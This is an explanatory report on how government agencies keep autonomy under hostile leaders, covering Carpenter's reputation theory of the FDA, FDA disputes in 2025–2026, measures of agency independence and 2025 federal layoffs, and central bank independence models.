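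Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive, a trade magazine, that the two usual accounts of the FDA fit its history badly. The drug industry and the American Medical Association fought many of the agency's new powers, which they would hardly have done if the industry had captured it. The agency was also flexible about drugs for HIV and cancer, which doesn't fit the view that it simply seized power wherever it could. An agency that guards its reputation can be strict in one decade and lenient in another, depending on what its audiences fear most.

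### Four kinds of reputation and three kinds of power

Carpenter divides an agency's reputation into four dimensions, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book, puts as questions:

- *Performance: did the agency get it right?* In 1937 an untested liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. FDA staff went to extraordinary lengths to take the rest of it out of shops and medicine cabinets, as a former employee of the agency recounts in Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*.
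- *Technical skill: does it have the knowledge and methods to get it right?* In the 1960s and 1970s the FDA's reviews were the world's "gold standard," and a growing number of countries copied its way of regulating drugs.
- *Correct procedure: does it follow the steps that law and science require?* In 2016 Janet Woodcock, the head of the drug center, overruled the center's own reviewers and approved Exondys, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, on limited evidence that it worked.
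- *Morality: does it protect people and show compassion?* Cancer and AIDS patients attacked the agency on this ground in the 1980s, because they were dying while it reviewed drugs that might have helped them.

One decision can improve one dimension of an agency's reputation and damage another. Approving Exondys probably looked compassionate to patients' families and careless to many scientists. Rimkutė (2022) explains in *Reputation and bureaucratic politics* that agencies therefore choose which dimension to stress and which audience to satisfy, and quotes Carpenter's advice for explaining what a regulator does: "look at the audience, and look at the threats."

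The FDA's reputation supports three forms of power. Directive power is the ability to order a company to do something, such as recall a product. Gatekeeping power is the ability to keep a drug off the market, and it affects companies years before they apply, because they design their trials around what the agency will accept. In 1982 Genentech, then a young biotechnology company, did not ask the FDA whether the measure of success in one of its trials was acceptable, and the agency rejected the product. Conceptual power, which no statute explicitly grants, is the ability to define the terms everyone else uses. The FDA codified the phases of clinical trials, made randomized trials the normal form of proof, and settled what "safety" and "efficacy" mean in practice.

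These powers differ in how easily a captured leader could use them. Whoever controls the FDA's top posts controls drug approval, which nearly every drug company needs. But the agency's concepts are also in textbooks, company procedures and foreign regulators' rules, where an American president can't easily change them.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

After the sulfanilamide deaths, a 1938 law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. But a company could start selling the drug after sixty days if the agency had not objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the sixty-day period each time. She had still not approved the drug when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects.

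Meanwhile, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee was struggling to pass a drug reform bill that the FDA had helped to draft. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published Morton Mintz's article about Kelsey, the "heroine" of the FDA. Carpenter found that staff of Kefauver's own subcommittee had leaked the story to Mintz to help the bill. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the law in October. The law gave the agency authority to judge whether drugs worked, as well as whether they were safe, and to regulate research on patients.

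As in 1906, the agency and its allies had a bill ready when a scandal broke. The 1962 law also went well beyond the scandal. *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, points out that thalidomide's problem was safety, which the FDA could already judge, while the law's main addition concerned efficacy. The episode is good evidence that the FDA could influence the powers it was given, but weaker evidence of autonomy from a president, since Kennedy was on Kelsey's side.

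The same critics argue that the medal taught FDA officials to delay, because nobody gets a medal for approving a good drug quickly.

### What the AIDS activists won

Between 1980 and 1992 the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review a new drug (Olson 2002, *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*). Economists had complained for years about a "drug lag" behind Europe, with little effect. AIDS activists had more success when they demonstrated outside the agency's headquarters and accused it of letting people die. The FDA expanded "compassionate use," which gives experimental drugs to patients who have no alternative. It also began to accept evidence from fewer trials and to accept surrogate endpoints, which are early signs, such as a blood measurement, used in place of longer survival.

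Many histories treat these changes as a defeat for the agency. In Carpenter's account, the agency adjusted to a new audience while keeping its principles and its power. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both predict concessions. The FDA kept the final decision on every drug, which favors Carpenter. But people with no formal authority over the agency had threatened its moral reputation and so made it do things it had resisted. An agency that depends on its reputation has to listen to anyone who can damage it, including a captured leader with a talent for publicity.

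At least one activist later regretted that the movement had helped put toxic drugs on the market without rigorous evidence that they worked.

### Approval as a waiting problem

Carpenter modeled drug approval as an optimal stopping problem, in which the agency must decide when to stop gathering information and act. Each month of review may reveal a danger, but it also leaves patients untreated and uses up the goodwill of companies and patient groups. The agency can end a delay at any time, but a wrong approval is much harder to undo, because by the time the agency withdraws the drug, many people have taken it and the mistake is public.

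A stripped-down version shows how this works. Suppose that a drug has a 20 percent chance of a hidden danger, and that each month of review has a 10 percent chance of exposing the danger if it exists. Let R be the cost to the agency of approving a dangerous drug, k the cost of a month's delay, and p the current probability that the drug is dangerous. Another month of review is worthwhile if

0.1 × p × R > k.

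Every month without bad news lowers p, so the agency eventually approves the drug unless it finds a danger first.

| Cost of a month's delay (k) | Cost of a wrong approval (R) | Months of review before approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 4 |
| 1 | 200 | 15 |

A patient group that makes delay 50% more damaging cuts the review from eight months to four. A scandal like thalidomide extends the review to fifteen months if it doubles the damage from a wrong approval. No one gives the agency an order or changes how it interprets the evidence in either case.

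Carpenter tested this idea in a 2002 study, *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, which compared review times across drugs while controlling for many clinical factors. The FDA approved drugs faster when the media covered the disease more, and when the richest organization representing its patients had more money. Review times also varied with the number of patient groups, but not linearly. They did not seem to depend on the party or ideology of presidents, congressional majorities or oversight committees.

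The results fit the waiting model well, but they don't prove it. A promising drug may attract both press coverage and donations to a patient group, and clinical controls can only partly account for this. The finding about politicians could mean that presidents were unable to influence individual approvals or that they rarely tried.

In *Approval Times for New Drugs*, Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added to its staff.

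In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency had to meet deadlines on nine out of ten applications. The limit was six months for priority drugs and twelve months for others, which Congress later cut to ten. In the model, waiting past the deadline brings a large one-time penalty. The agency could lose fee money, but Carpenter told Harvard Magazine, in *Prescription for Error?* (2008), that the main penalty was criticism from investors, analysts and patient groups.

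The deadlines clearly changed the timing of approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) analyzed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. No such peak appeared before the deadlines existed.

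It is less clear whether the rush made drugs less safe. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes an earlier version of the research, in which 14 percent of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 others. The FDA found errors in the data, and the corrected figures were 15 percent and 5 percent. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter stood by the conclusion.

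The 2012 paper, which covered 337 drugs, estimated that approval just before a deadline multiplied the odds of a later black-box warning (the most serious kind on a drug's label) by 3.3 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.9. The withdrawal estimate is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, and its standard error implies a range from about 1.5 to about 32. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors and still contained clear errors.

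The simple model gives another reason for caution. Approving the drug in the table's first row after six months instead of eight raises the remaining chance of danger only from 9.7 to 11.7 percent. Other numbers would give a bigger gap, but stopping slightly early probably can't alone produce an effect as large as the estimated one. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the agency skimped on the last stages of review. FDA staff told government inspectors that they rushed to finish drug labels, and drugs under deadlines were less likely to go before outside advisers.

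Deadlines also limit an agency's ability to resist by waiting. An official who doubts an order from above can often ask for more data, but that is harder when Congress, investors and patients are tracking the deadline.

### The FDA since January 2025

By 2010 Carpenter already thought that the FDA's reputation and power had declined appreciably. In 2000, 61 percent of Americans said that the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective. By 2006, after it had reacted slowly to evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, only 36 percent did. Attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccines then split along party lines, so the agency's support lost some of its multiplicity. (Carpenter and colleagues published a national survey of trust in the FDA in 2024, before the events that have tested it most.)

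The FDA lost staff quickly, with cuts that the Asterisk reviewer puts at an estimated 15 percent of employees. Perrone and Kim (2026) report in *Marty Makary resigns as Trump's FDA chief* that virtually all senior career officials resigned, retired or were pushed out within a year. Six people ran the drug center in one year. One of them, the longtime cancer specialist Rick Pazdur, announced his retirement three weeks into the job after clashing with the commissioner, Marty Makary, over drug reviews.

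The expertise gap protects an agency only if the leader believes the agency's experts know more. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who oversees the FDA, had openly said he distrusted the agency and its employees. A leader who thinks the experts are wrong sees little reason to keep them, however much they know. A captured leader could come to the same view if the adviser steering the leader disparaged the experts for long enough.

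These are the best-documented disputes. The accounts come from Perrone and Kim and, for Novavax, from ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). Sara Brenner was then a senior FDA official, and Vinay Prasad ran the vaccine center.

| Decision | What political leaders did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, April 2025 | Brenner told vaccine staff to delay an expected approval | Approval a month later, with restrictions and follow-up requirements new to the agency |
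| New COVID-19 shots | Prasad repeatedly overruled staff | Fewer people were eligible |
| Standards for all vaccines, November 2025 | Prasad planned a wholesale overhaul | The FDA had not released the plan by May 2026 |
| Moderna's flu vaccine, February 2026 | Prasad refused to consider the application | The agency reversed itself |
| Fruit-flavored e-cigarettes, May 2026 | The administration wanted approval, which Makary opposed | The agency authorized them, and Makary resigned a week later |

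So political leaders could change a decision about a single product within about three months of the inauguration. Changing the agency's general standards took longer. When Makary left after thirteen months, the existing rules were largely still in place, and most of his programs had not gone through the formal rulemaking that would make them hard to reverse.

A leader may not need to change the rules, though. Makary's voucher program gave faster reviews to drugs that the administration favored, and Democrats in Congress and outside lawyers questioned whether it was legal. BioCentury's *Makary's embrace of ideology, conspiracies puts FDA at risk* (2025), an editor's commentary in the trade press, accused the commissioner of personally making regulatory decisions and linking approvals to deals on drug prices and investment in American factories. If that is right, political leaders were using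 the agency's gatekeeping power to bargain over matters unrelated to whether a drug works. Using an approval this way takes very little knowledge of pharmacology, so the expertise gap offers hardly any protection against it.

The program did not please all the companies it was meant to help. According to *Breaking News* (2026), a repost of a newsletter from the health news site STAT, Sanofi asked the FDA to remove its diabetes drug teplizumab from the program. Anonymous sources said the drug center's director, Tracy Beth Høeg, had disagreed with a staff decision to approve the drug. The agency missed its target date of April 21.

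### Whether the old coalition defended the agency

Parts of the coalition did act, and they won several fights. Moderna said it would formally challenge the refusal to review its flu vaccine and asked the White House to step in. Tradeoffs' *As Drama at Trump's FDA Subsides, Doubts and Damage Linger* (2026) reports that Prasad, not the staff, had refused the review. Pressure from the White House overturned his decision. Specialty drugmakers and rare-disease patient groups got Prasad pushed out twice in less than a year. A dozen former FDA commissioners publicly denounced the plan to overhaul vaccine approvals, which then stalled, although internal confusion may have stalled it anyway.

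All of these fights were about a product, a plan or a person. The loss of career staff provoked no comparable fight. A company whose drug is rejected has lost something specific and knows whom to call. The departure of an experienced reviewer harms every company a little, but none enough to start a quarrel with the president. Wiley's allies had also found it easier to fight a single dismissal than a gradual loss. Having many supporters helps an agency only if they want the same thing protected.

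The opponents also had access to the White House. The president reportedly pressed Makary to approve flavored e-cigarettes after meeting executives of the tobacco company Reynolds American, according to Weixel (2026), in *Next FDA chief to face similar headwinds after Makary's ouster*. Makary told people close to him that he could not approve them in good conscience, and Jewett (2026), in *F.D.A. Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Weeks of Pressure*, gives this as the reason he left. Anti-abortion groups accused him of stalling a review of the abortion pill mifepristone. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, told Democracy Now!, in *FDA Chief Pushed Out in Latest Sign of Public Health Chaos*, that "nobody was happy with what he did."

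Much of the successful pressure on the FDA therefore went through the president. The White House had a reason to listen because it considered several of these groups important to Republican chances in the November 2026 elections. The parties steering a captured leader might allow similar concessions only on decisions they cared little about.

Courts were less suited to this kind of dispute because they generally rule on final decisions, and an informal order to wait, or a refusal that the agency soon withdraws, gives them little to rule on. The staff's most effective remaining option may have been the press. Through steady leaks, the public learned about overruled reviewers and low morale. Such exposure is desirable when an agency has a captured leader, even if it does not reverse the decisions.

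It is hard to say how much of this the FDA's lost reputation explains. The president could always appoint the agency's leaders, and those leaders could always overrule the staff, as Woodcock did in 2016. A strong reputation may have discouraged earlier presidents from using these powers, or they may not have wanted to use them. The Asterisk reviewer blames a general collapse of trust in institutions rather than the FDA's own mistakes. Comparing the FDA with an agency that kept its reputation under the same president would be more informative than further detail about the FDA alone.

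Congress did refuse the president one thing, his August 2026 choice of Heidi Overton, a White House policy official, to replace Makary. Inquisitr's *White House withdraws Heidi Overton FDA nomination amid GOP doubts* (2026) explains that Republicans held only 12 of the 23 seats on the Senate health committee, so a single defection could sink the nomination if every Democrat opposed it. The White House withdrew the nomination on November 17, the day before the committee was due to vote.

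The refusal did not give the Senate a say in who runs the agency. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer and friend of Donald Trump Jr., had been acting commissioner since May. When he resigned, effective December 4, the administration replaced him with Brenner, who had ordered the Novavax delay, helped run the voucher program, and most recently been Kennedy's senior counselor. An acting head can usually serve for 210 days without Senate approval. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and some analysts quoted in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) expect the FDA to have no permanent chief for the rest of the president's term.

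## Statistical measures of autonomy across agencies

Carpenter's archival research and the FDA's history cover only a handful of the several hundred US federal agencies. If reputation and varied allies protect agencies in general, the agencies that have them should lose less when a hostile president takes office. The staff cuts of 2025 came close to testing this, because one president targeted many agencies at once. Agencies seen as liberal were clearly more likely to have layoffs. The evidence on reputation is much weaker, mainly because nobody seems to have included a good measure of it in the same analysis.

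### Counting legal protections

*What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin 2013; final version 2015) recorded 50 legal features of 321 federal agencies to provide a finer measure than the division scholars had long used between independent commissions and all other American agencies. That division turned out to be misleading, because members of the Federal Communications Commission, which most people would call independent, are not protected by statute from removal without cause, while six bureaus inside ordinary departments have members who are.

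Selin assumed that agencies with more underlying independence tend to have more of these features, and used a statistical model to place each agency on two scales:

- *Limits on who runs the agency.* These include fixed and staggered terms, for-cause protection, and rules about expertise or party. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for example, may have no more than three members from one party, and all of them must be respected experts in nuclear safety without significant financial ties to the Energy Department or its contractors.
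- *Limits on political review of its policies.* Some agencies don't have to send their rules and budgets to the White House for review. Some can go to court with their own lawyers instead of the Justice Department's, or can raise and spend money without an annual appropriation.

The first scale roughly covers a leader's powers to appoint and dismiss, and the second covers review and funding. Selin found that limits on review affected how responsive agencies seemed to politicians, so earlier work that looked only at terms and dismissal had missed an important factor.

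Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) concluded in *The independence of regulatory authorities* that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to be independent in practice.

*Dismantling Independence*, Piper's report from the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, counts 33 full-time U.S. federal boards and commissions, 17 of which have members who can legally be fired only for cause. President Trump fired or tried to fire protected members at 12 of those 17, or 71 percent. Piper also counts dismissals of Democrats at 11 commissions that must balance the parties, but describes these 11 inconsistently, so some may also be among the 12. Even if none of the 11 had for-cause protection, the rate among the 16 unprotected commissions would be 69 percent. There is no sign that the legal protection deterred the president.

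The Supreme Court has since removed part of what the index measures. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held that the Federal Trade Commission's for-cause protection was unconstitutional, as The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) explains.

Having several members may slow a leader down in a way that the index was not designed to capture. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, counts fifteen commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month during the first nine months of Trump's second term. Dismissals can immediately leave a commission unable to vote, but the president may then be unable to redirect it until he fills the seats. This delay is not guaranteed, since the Consumer Product Safety Commission has gone on setting standards and settling cases with one member out of five.

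### Measuring staff and asking officials

The simplest measure of an agency's capacity is the number of people it employs, but this doesn't measure what they can do. When the Interior Department moved the headquarters of its Bureau of Land Management to Colorado in 2019, many experienced employees retired or found other jobs instead of moving. An agency can hire new staff much faster than it can rebuild lost experience. Personnel records that include education, pay and length of service are therefore better evidence of capacity than the number of employees alone.

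Caughey and colleagues propose a longer list of indicators, such as the share of political appointees, how many leaders the agency promotes from within, whether it can run its own investigations, and how many of its policies other bodies have overturned. They warn that a count of overturned policies may mislead, since an agency may not attempt policies it expects others to overturn.

Their scheme treats the main parts of autonomy as necessary conditions, so the indicators should be combined in a way that doesn't let strength in one part make up for weakness in another. Suppose an agency scores 0.9 for forming its own goals, 0.9 for resources, and 0.1 for freedom from punishment. Its average is 0.63, but if each part is necessary, the agency is barely autonomous and the lowest score is a better summary. They do not score any actual agencies, so it is not clear how much using the lowest score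 would change the rankings.

Surveys of officials can show how an agency works in practice. Bersch and Fukuyama's 2018 survey of Brazilian officials is one of the better examples because they measured capacity separately, from administrative records rather than opinions. About 60 percent of the survey's respondents were political appointees, and the rest were career civil servants. According to the CDDRL brief, the administrative records covered more than 326,000 employees of 95 federal agencies, and capacity was measured by agencies' resources, salaries, length of careers, and the share of staff in core or expert careers.

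The link between perceived independence and perceived performance held after Bersch and Fukuyama controlled for party membership, type of appointment, years of service, and the agency's budget and size. The relationship varied with capacity, which they had expected because an agency without expertise or money can't do much with its freedom. Less independence might even help a weak agency if politicians use their influence to appoint qualified people.

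The brief reports the direction of these results but not their size. Two features of the study also limit what it can show about a captured leader. First, it measures whether independent agencies perform well, not whether they can stay independent when a president objects. Second, Brazilian presidents govern through coalitions of many parties. The brief suggests that independence helps there because it keeps these partners from interfering, and a single determined leader may pose a different problem.

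In a much larger American dataset, Smith and Yackee used surveys of state administrators to score the policy discretion of 8,955 state agencies, based on the idea that discretion comes from governors, legislators and interest groups. The scores have a similar limitation because they measure how much freedom administrators think they have, which an administrator who has never opposed the governor may overestimate.

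### Measuring reputation

Reputation is the hardest of these to measure, although Carpenter's theory depends on it most. One method, which Caughey and colleagues attribute to Bellodi, is to score what legislators say about agencies in their speeches. These scores can go back many years and so measure an agency's reputation before any attack on it, but they reflect the views of only one of its audiences.

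Polls cover another audience, the public. In July 2024, six months before Trump returned to office, Pew Research Center surveyed 9,424 adults about 16 agencies for *Americans see many federal agencies favorably* (2024). More people had a favorable than an unfavorable view of 13 of them. Clear majorities in both parties viewed the National Park Service, the Postal Service and NASA favorably. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was viewed favorably by 78 percent of Democrats but only 33 percent of Republicans, and the Environmental Protection Agency by 73 and 32 percent. In Carpenter's terms, these two agencies lacked multiplicity, because their support came mostly from one party.

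Polls also partly measure what people think of whoever is in charge. In the 2024 poll, 41 percent of Republicans viewed the Department of Homeland Security favorably, a smaller share than among Democrats. By August 2025, 68 percent of Republicans did, compared with 26 percent of Democrats, according to Axios' *Got views on DOJ or ICE?* (2025). Axios' *Americans' ratings for key federal agencies plunge* (2025) reports a similar shift in Gallup's ratings of six other agencies. Overall approval fell sharply, but Republicans' ratings mostly improved.

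A researcher testing whether reputation protected an agency therefore needs a poll from before the change of leader. The reversal also counts against the theory, at least in a polarized country. A leader who takes over an agency may quickly win it new supporters in the leader's own party, the people whose objections would have done the leader the most damage.

### Why an agency left alone may not be strong

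An agency that the leader leaves alone may be strong or may already agree with the leader, and a statistician who cannot tell which can badly misjudge the agency's autonomy. Even a perfect measure of reputation would not solve this problem, which is called observational equivalence.

Suppose 50 agencies have strong reputations and 50 have weak ones. The strong agencies have had more freedom to develop their own aims, so a new leader disagrees with 40 of them but with only 10 of the weak ones. The leader attacks all 10 of those weak agencies but only 20 of the 40 strong ones, because attacking a strong agency is politically damaging.

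| Reputation | Agencies | Leader disagrees with | Leader attacks | Leader leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Weak | 50 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Among agencies that disagreed with the leader, the leader attacked 50 percent of those with strong reputations and all of those with weak ones, so a strong reputation halved the risk of attack. Across all agencies, the rates were 40 percent and 20 percent, which makes a strong reputation appear to double the risk. Reputation protected only 20 of the 70 agencies that the leader left alone, since the other 50 had no disagreement with the leader.

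A useful study therefore needs to measure the disagreement between an agency and political leaders as well as the agency's reputation. Researchers have often studied changes in control of the presidency or Congress, which alter the disagreement without changing the agency. If the agency's policies stay the same, they take this as a sign of autonomy. Caughey and colleagues object that such studies can cover only public controversies and so miss intimidation behind the scenes. But a new president who openly attacks dozens of agencies at least creates many public controversies to study in the same year.

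### Which agencies had layoffs in 2025

In *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office*, DeSilver (2026) calculated from government data that the federal workforce shrank by 10.3 percent in 2025, a net loss of nearly 238,000 people. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) lost 92.4 percent of its staff and the Education Department 42.6 percent, while Homeland Security lost 1.6 percent. American University (2026) found deep cuts at agencies that seemed hostile to the president's agenda, such as the Minority Business Development Agency, which lost 51 percent, but these examples don't show how general the pattern is.

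The most detailed statistical analysis is Wu (2025), *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*. It examines which of 123 agencies had forced layoffs by May 12, 2025, in the campaign that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) coordinated. Wu built on work by the political scientist Adam Bonica, who had used a 2014 survey in which more than 1,500 federal executives judged whether agencies' policy views were liberal or conservative. The survey took place eleven years before the layoffs, so the layoffs can't have influenced the answers.

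The ideology score runs from −2 for liberal agencies to +2 for conservative ones, according to R-bloggers' *Political ideology and DOGE layoffs*. In Wu's regression, which also controlled for budget and staff numbers, an agency scored one point more liberal had about 3.3 times the odds of layoffs (roughly 1.7 to 6.5, based on the standard error). If a fairly conservative agency had a 20 percent chance of layoffs, a similar agency one point more liberal would have had about a 45 percent chance. Budget and staff numbers did not clearly predict layoffs once ideology was in the model.

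Because the 2014 survey was old, Wu also used three large language models to pick which agency in each of 7,503 pairs people perceive as more liberal. The resulting scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with the survey and led to the same conclusion. Wu then used one of the models to rank agencies as "knowledge institutions," meaning those that produce, distribute or legitimize knowledge. The National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and NASA were near the top. Agencies that ranked higher as knowledge institutions were more likely to have layoffs, even among agencies with the same ideology score.

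The result for knowledge institutions is less certain than the one for ideology. It is only about 2.2 standard errors from zero, and no earlier measure exists to check the ranking against. Wu chose models released before the layoffs, so their training data could not include information about who lost their jobs, but it probably included years of public threats against some of these agencies.

Later headcounts only partly fit the result. The National Science Foundation lost 30.3 percent of its staff in 2025, but NASA lost only 6.3 percent. These losses may leave out people who had agreed to leave but were still on the payroll at the December count. APS News (2026) reports that the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12 percent, more than in the previous 26 years combined. That is not much more than the 10.3 percent drop in the whole federal workforce.

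The result, if right, is compatible with the earlier model, in which a large expertise gap V makes a leader more likely to defer. V protects an agency only against redirection, and layoffs mostly halt work rather than redirect it.

The ideology result is harder to interpret because two explanations would produce the same regression coefficient. The more obvious one is that liberal agencies wanted things the president did not, so b was large. The other is that an agency with a liberal image tends to have most of its allies in one party, which makes C small for a Republican president. Wu makes no claim about causes.

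### Size, popularity and legal structure

Wu's yes-or-no measure of layoffs treats USAID the same as an agency that laid off a few dozen people, and it leaves out people who took a buyout. Percentage losses show a different relationship with agency size. Among the 29 departments and agencies that DeSilver lists, the eight with more than 100,000 employees lost a median of 8.5 percent of their staff, while the nine with fewer than 10,000 lost a median of 28.8 percent. Small agencies may have lost more because they have fewer defenders. Large ones may have lost less because seven of the eight do military, veterans', security or law enforcement work, which this president favored. These figures can't separate the two explanations.

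Comparing the 2024 poll with the staff losses gives a rough test of whether popularity protects agencies. The text of Pew Research Center's article gives overall approval figures for six of the agencies on DeSilver's list, if the Treasury's figure is used for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which employs most Treasury staff. The comparison is incomplete because the text gives no such figure for other agencies on the list that the poll covered, including the Environmental Protection Agency and Homeland Security.

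| Agency | Favorable view, July 2024 | Change in staff during 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | 67% | −6.3% |
| Transportation | 53% | −6.9% |
| Social Security | 53% | −12.5% |
| Education | 44% | −42.6% |
| Justice | 43% | −8.5% |
| IRS (all of Treasury) | 38% | −23.2% |

More popular agencies tended to lose less, with a correlation of −0.54 between approval and the percentage lost. But with only six agencies, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong more than a quarter of the time. The comparison also doesn't account for ideology, which may explain both approval and losses. The pattern is compatible with Carpenter's theory but adds very little support for it.

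Popularity did not make an agency safe. Axios' *Most Americans have positive view of agencies Trump is targeting* (February 2025) reported that the National Weather Service had the highest approval of any agency in an Economist/YouGov poll, at 76 percent, while the administration was targeting its parent agency.

Lewis (2026), in *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System*, suggests why general approval might matter so little. Earlier presidents avoided legally doubtful actions partly because a defeat in court was embarrassing. Trump could present a defeat to his supporters as proof that he was fighting a corrupt system, so he had little reason to hold back unless he began to lose those supporters. In the model's terms, C can be negative when a leader's own voters dislike an agency. A better study would therefore measure the opinions of the groups the leader depends on rather than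 the average opinion of the whole public.

Legal structure did not obviously protect agencies' staff either. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau both get their money from outside annual appropriations, which should count as independence on Selin's second scale, but they lost 14.2 and 28.8 percent of their staff, respectively. A separate budget protects an agency from Congress, but not from a new head who wants to shrink it. The government's dataset leaves out the Federal Reserve, which would be the most interesting comparison.

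The share of workers with less than two years' experience fell from 16.2 to 10.3 percent, and DeSilver's figures suggest that this was mostly because the government hired fewer people. There were about 161,000 fewer such workers at the end of 2025 than a year before, and the government hired about 147,000 fewer people in 2025 than in 2024. Most of these workers were still on probation and easier to dismiss, but job protection for longer-serving staff may explain little of the change. The fall may therefore be weak evidence that the law protected individual employees better than it protected agencies.

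Comparisons between agencies also assume that what happens to one doesn't affect the others. Lewis notes that the president removed the leaders of the bodies that enforce civil service law, including the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed employees. When the board lost its quorum, employees throughout the government lost a way to contest their dismissal, but in a regression this would count as one attack on one small agency.

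### What staff losses reveal about redirection

Staff losses are a better measure of how easily a leader can weaken an agency than of how easily the leader can redirect it. To redirect an agency, a leader would want to replace people who object with people who don't. So far there is little evidence that the cuts did this. Fenizia and Makridis (2026), in *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce*, found no evidence of partisan differences in who left federal jobs. This is in some tension with the finding that agencies seen as liberal were hit harder, but employees' own politics can differ from their agency's image. If the departures were politically neutral, agencies lost expertise without the remaining staff becoming much closer to the president's aims.

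New hiring could do more to change an agency's aims. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the most conservative agencies in Wu's ranking, added about 7,500 employees in 2025, growing by 36.1 percent while most of the government shrank. (American University repeats a figure of 120 percent, which probably counts only officers and agents.) In an analysis of layoffs, such an agency would count as one that escaped attack. But a captured leader may have the most influence over an agency that already shares the leader's stated aims and has just hired thousands of people under that leader. Data on staff losses would not show whether such an agency could refuse an order.

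## Central banks in cross-country data, market reactions and records of political pressure

Central banks' ability to refuse a leader is easier to observe than that of most agencies, because presidents and prime ministers often demand lower interest rates in public and the bank has to set a rate within weeks. Central bank independence means freedom to set monetary policy without instruction from the government. Most countries have written some independence into law since the 1980s, but these laws are a poor guide to which banks can resist political pressure. Opposition from people who would lose money if the bank gave in seems to matter more, though they mainly want low inflation and sound debts and may not defend the bank on anything else.

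### Why a government would give up control of interest rates

A government facing an election has a reason to want lower interest rates, because they usually raise spending and employment for a while and prices somewhat later. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, recounts in *Central bank independence* (2026) how economists built a theory on this. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best plan to announce may no longer be the best to follow once people have acted on it. Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983.

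Let π be inflation and y the output gap, which is how far output lies above its normal level. Output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected:

y = a(π − expected π).

The government dislikes inflation but would like output to be k above normal. Its loss is

π² + λ(y − k)²,

where λ is the weight it puts on output. People first agree wages and prices based on the inflation they expect, and then the government chooses π. With expectations fixed, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives π = λa(k − y). But people can work this out too, so they expect exactly the inflation that the government will choose. There is then no surprise, y is zero, and inflation settles at λak.

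With a = 1, k = 4 and λ = 0.5, inflation settles at 2 percent.

| Situation | Inflation | Output gap | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero inflation and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| People foresee that the government would break it | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The government is always tempted to break a promise that people believe, since doing so cuts its loss from 8 to 5.33. People know this, so the government ends up with a loss of 12 and no extra output. Economists call the extra 2 points of inflation the inflation bias.

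In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing monetary policy to a central banker who puts less weight on output (a lower λ) than the government does. If the banker's λ is 0.1, inflation settles at 0.4 percent, and the government's loss, still measured with its own λ of 0.5, falls from 12 to 8.16. But such a banker does less to cushion the economy. If a recession or boom arrives after people have set wages, a banker with a λ of 0.5 lets two-thirds of the shock reach output, while one with a λ of 0.1 lets through 91 percent. With these numbers, the government still gains from the stricter banker unless shocks are very large, with a standard deviation above about 6.6 percent of output.

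Expertise plays no part in this model. The leader wants an agency with different aims, whereas the leader in the earlier model of deference tolerates them in order to use the agency's expertise. But once people expect inflation of 0.4 percent, the government is again tempted to overrule the banker, because it can then choose 1.47 percent, lift output by 1.07 percent and cut its own loss from 8.16 to 6.45. It will leave the banker alone only if overruling carries a political cost, C, of more than about 1.7. That cost would have to come from the law, the bank's reputation or the government's creditors.

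### Scoring the law

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published one of the most widely used indices of legal independence in 1992. They scored sixteen provisions of central bank statutes from 0 to 1, covering the governor's appointment, term and dismissal, who decides policy, whether price stability is the main goal, and how much the bank may lend to the government. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, a five-year term 0.5, and a term of less than four years 0. Davide Romelli's newer index covers 42 provisions, adding the bank's own finances and its reporting duties, and has yearly data for more than 150 countries.

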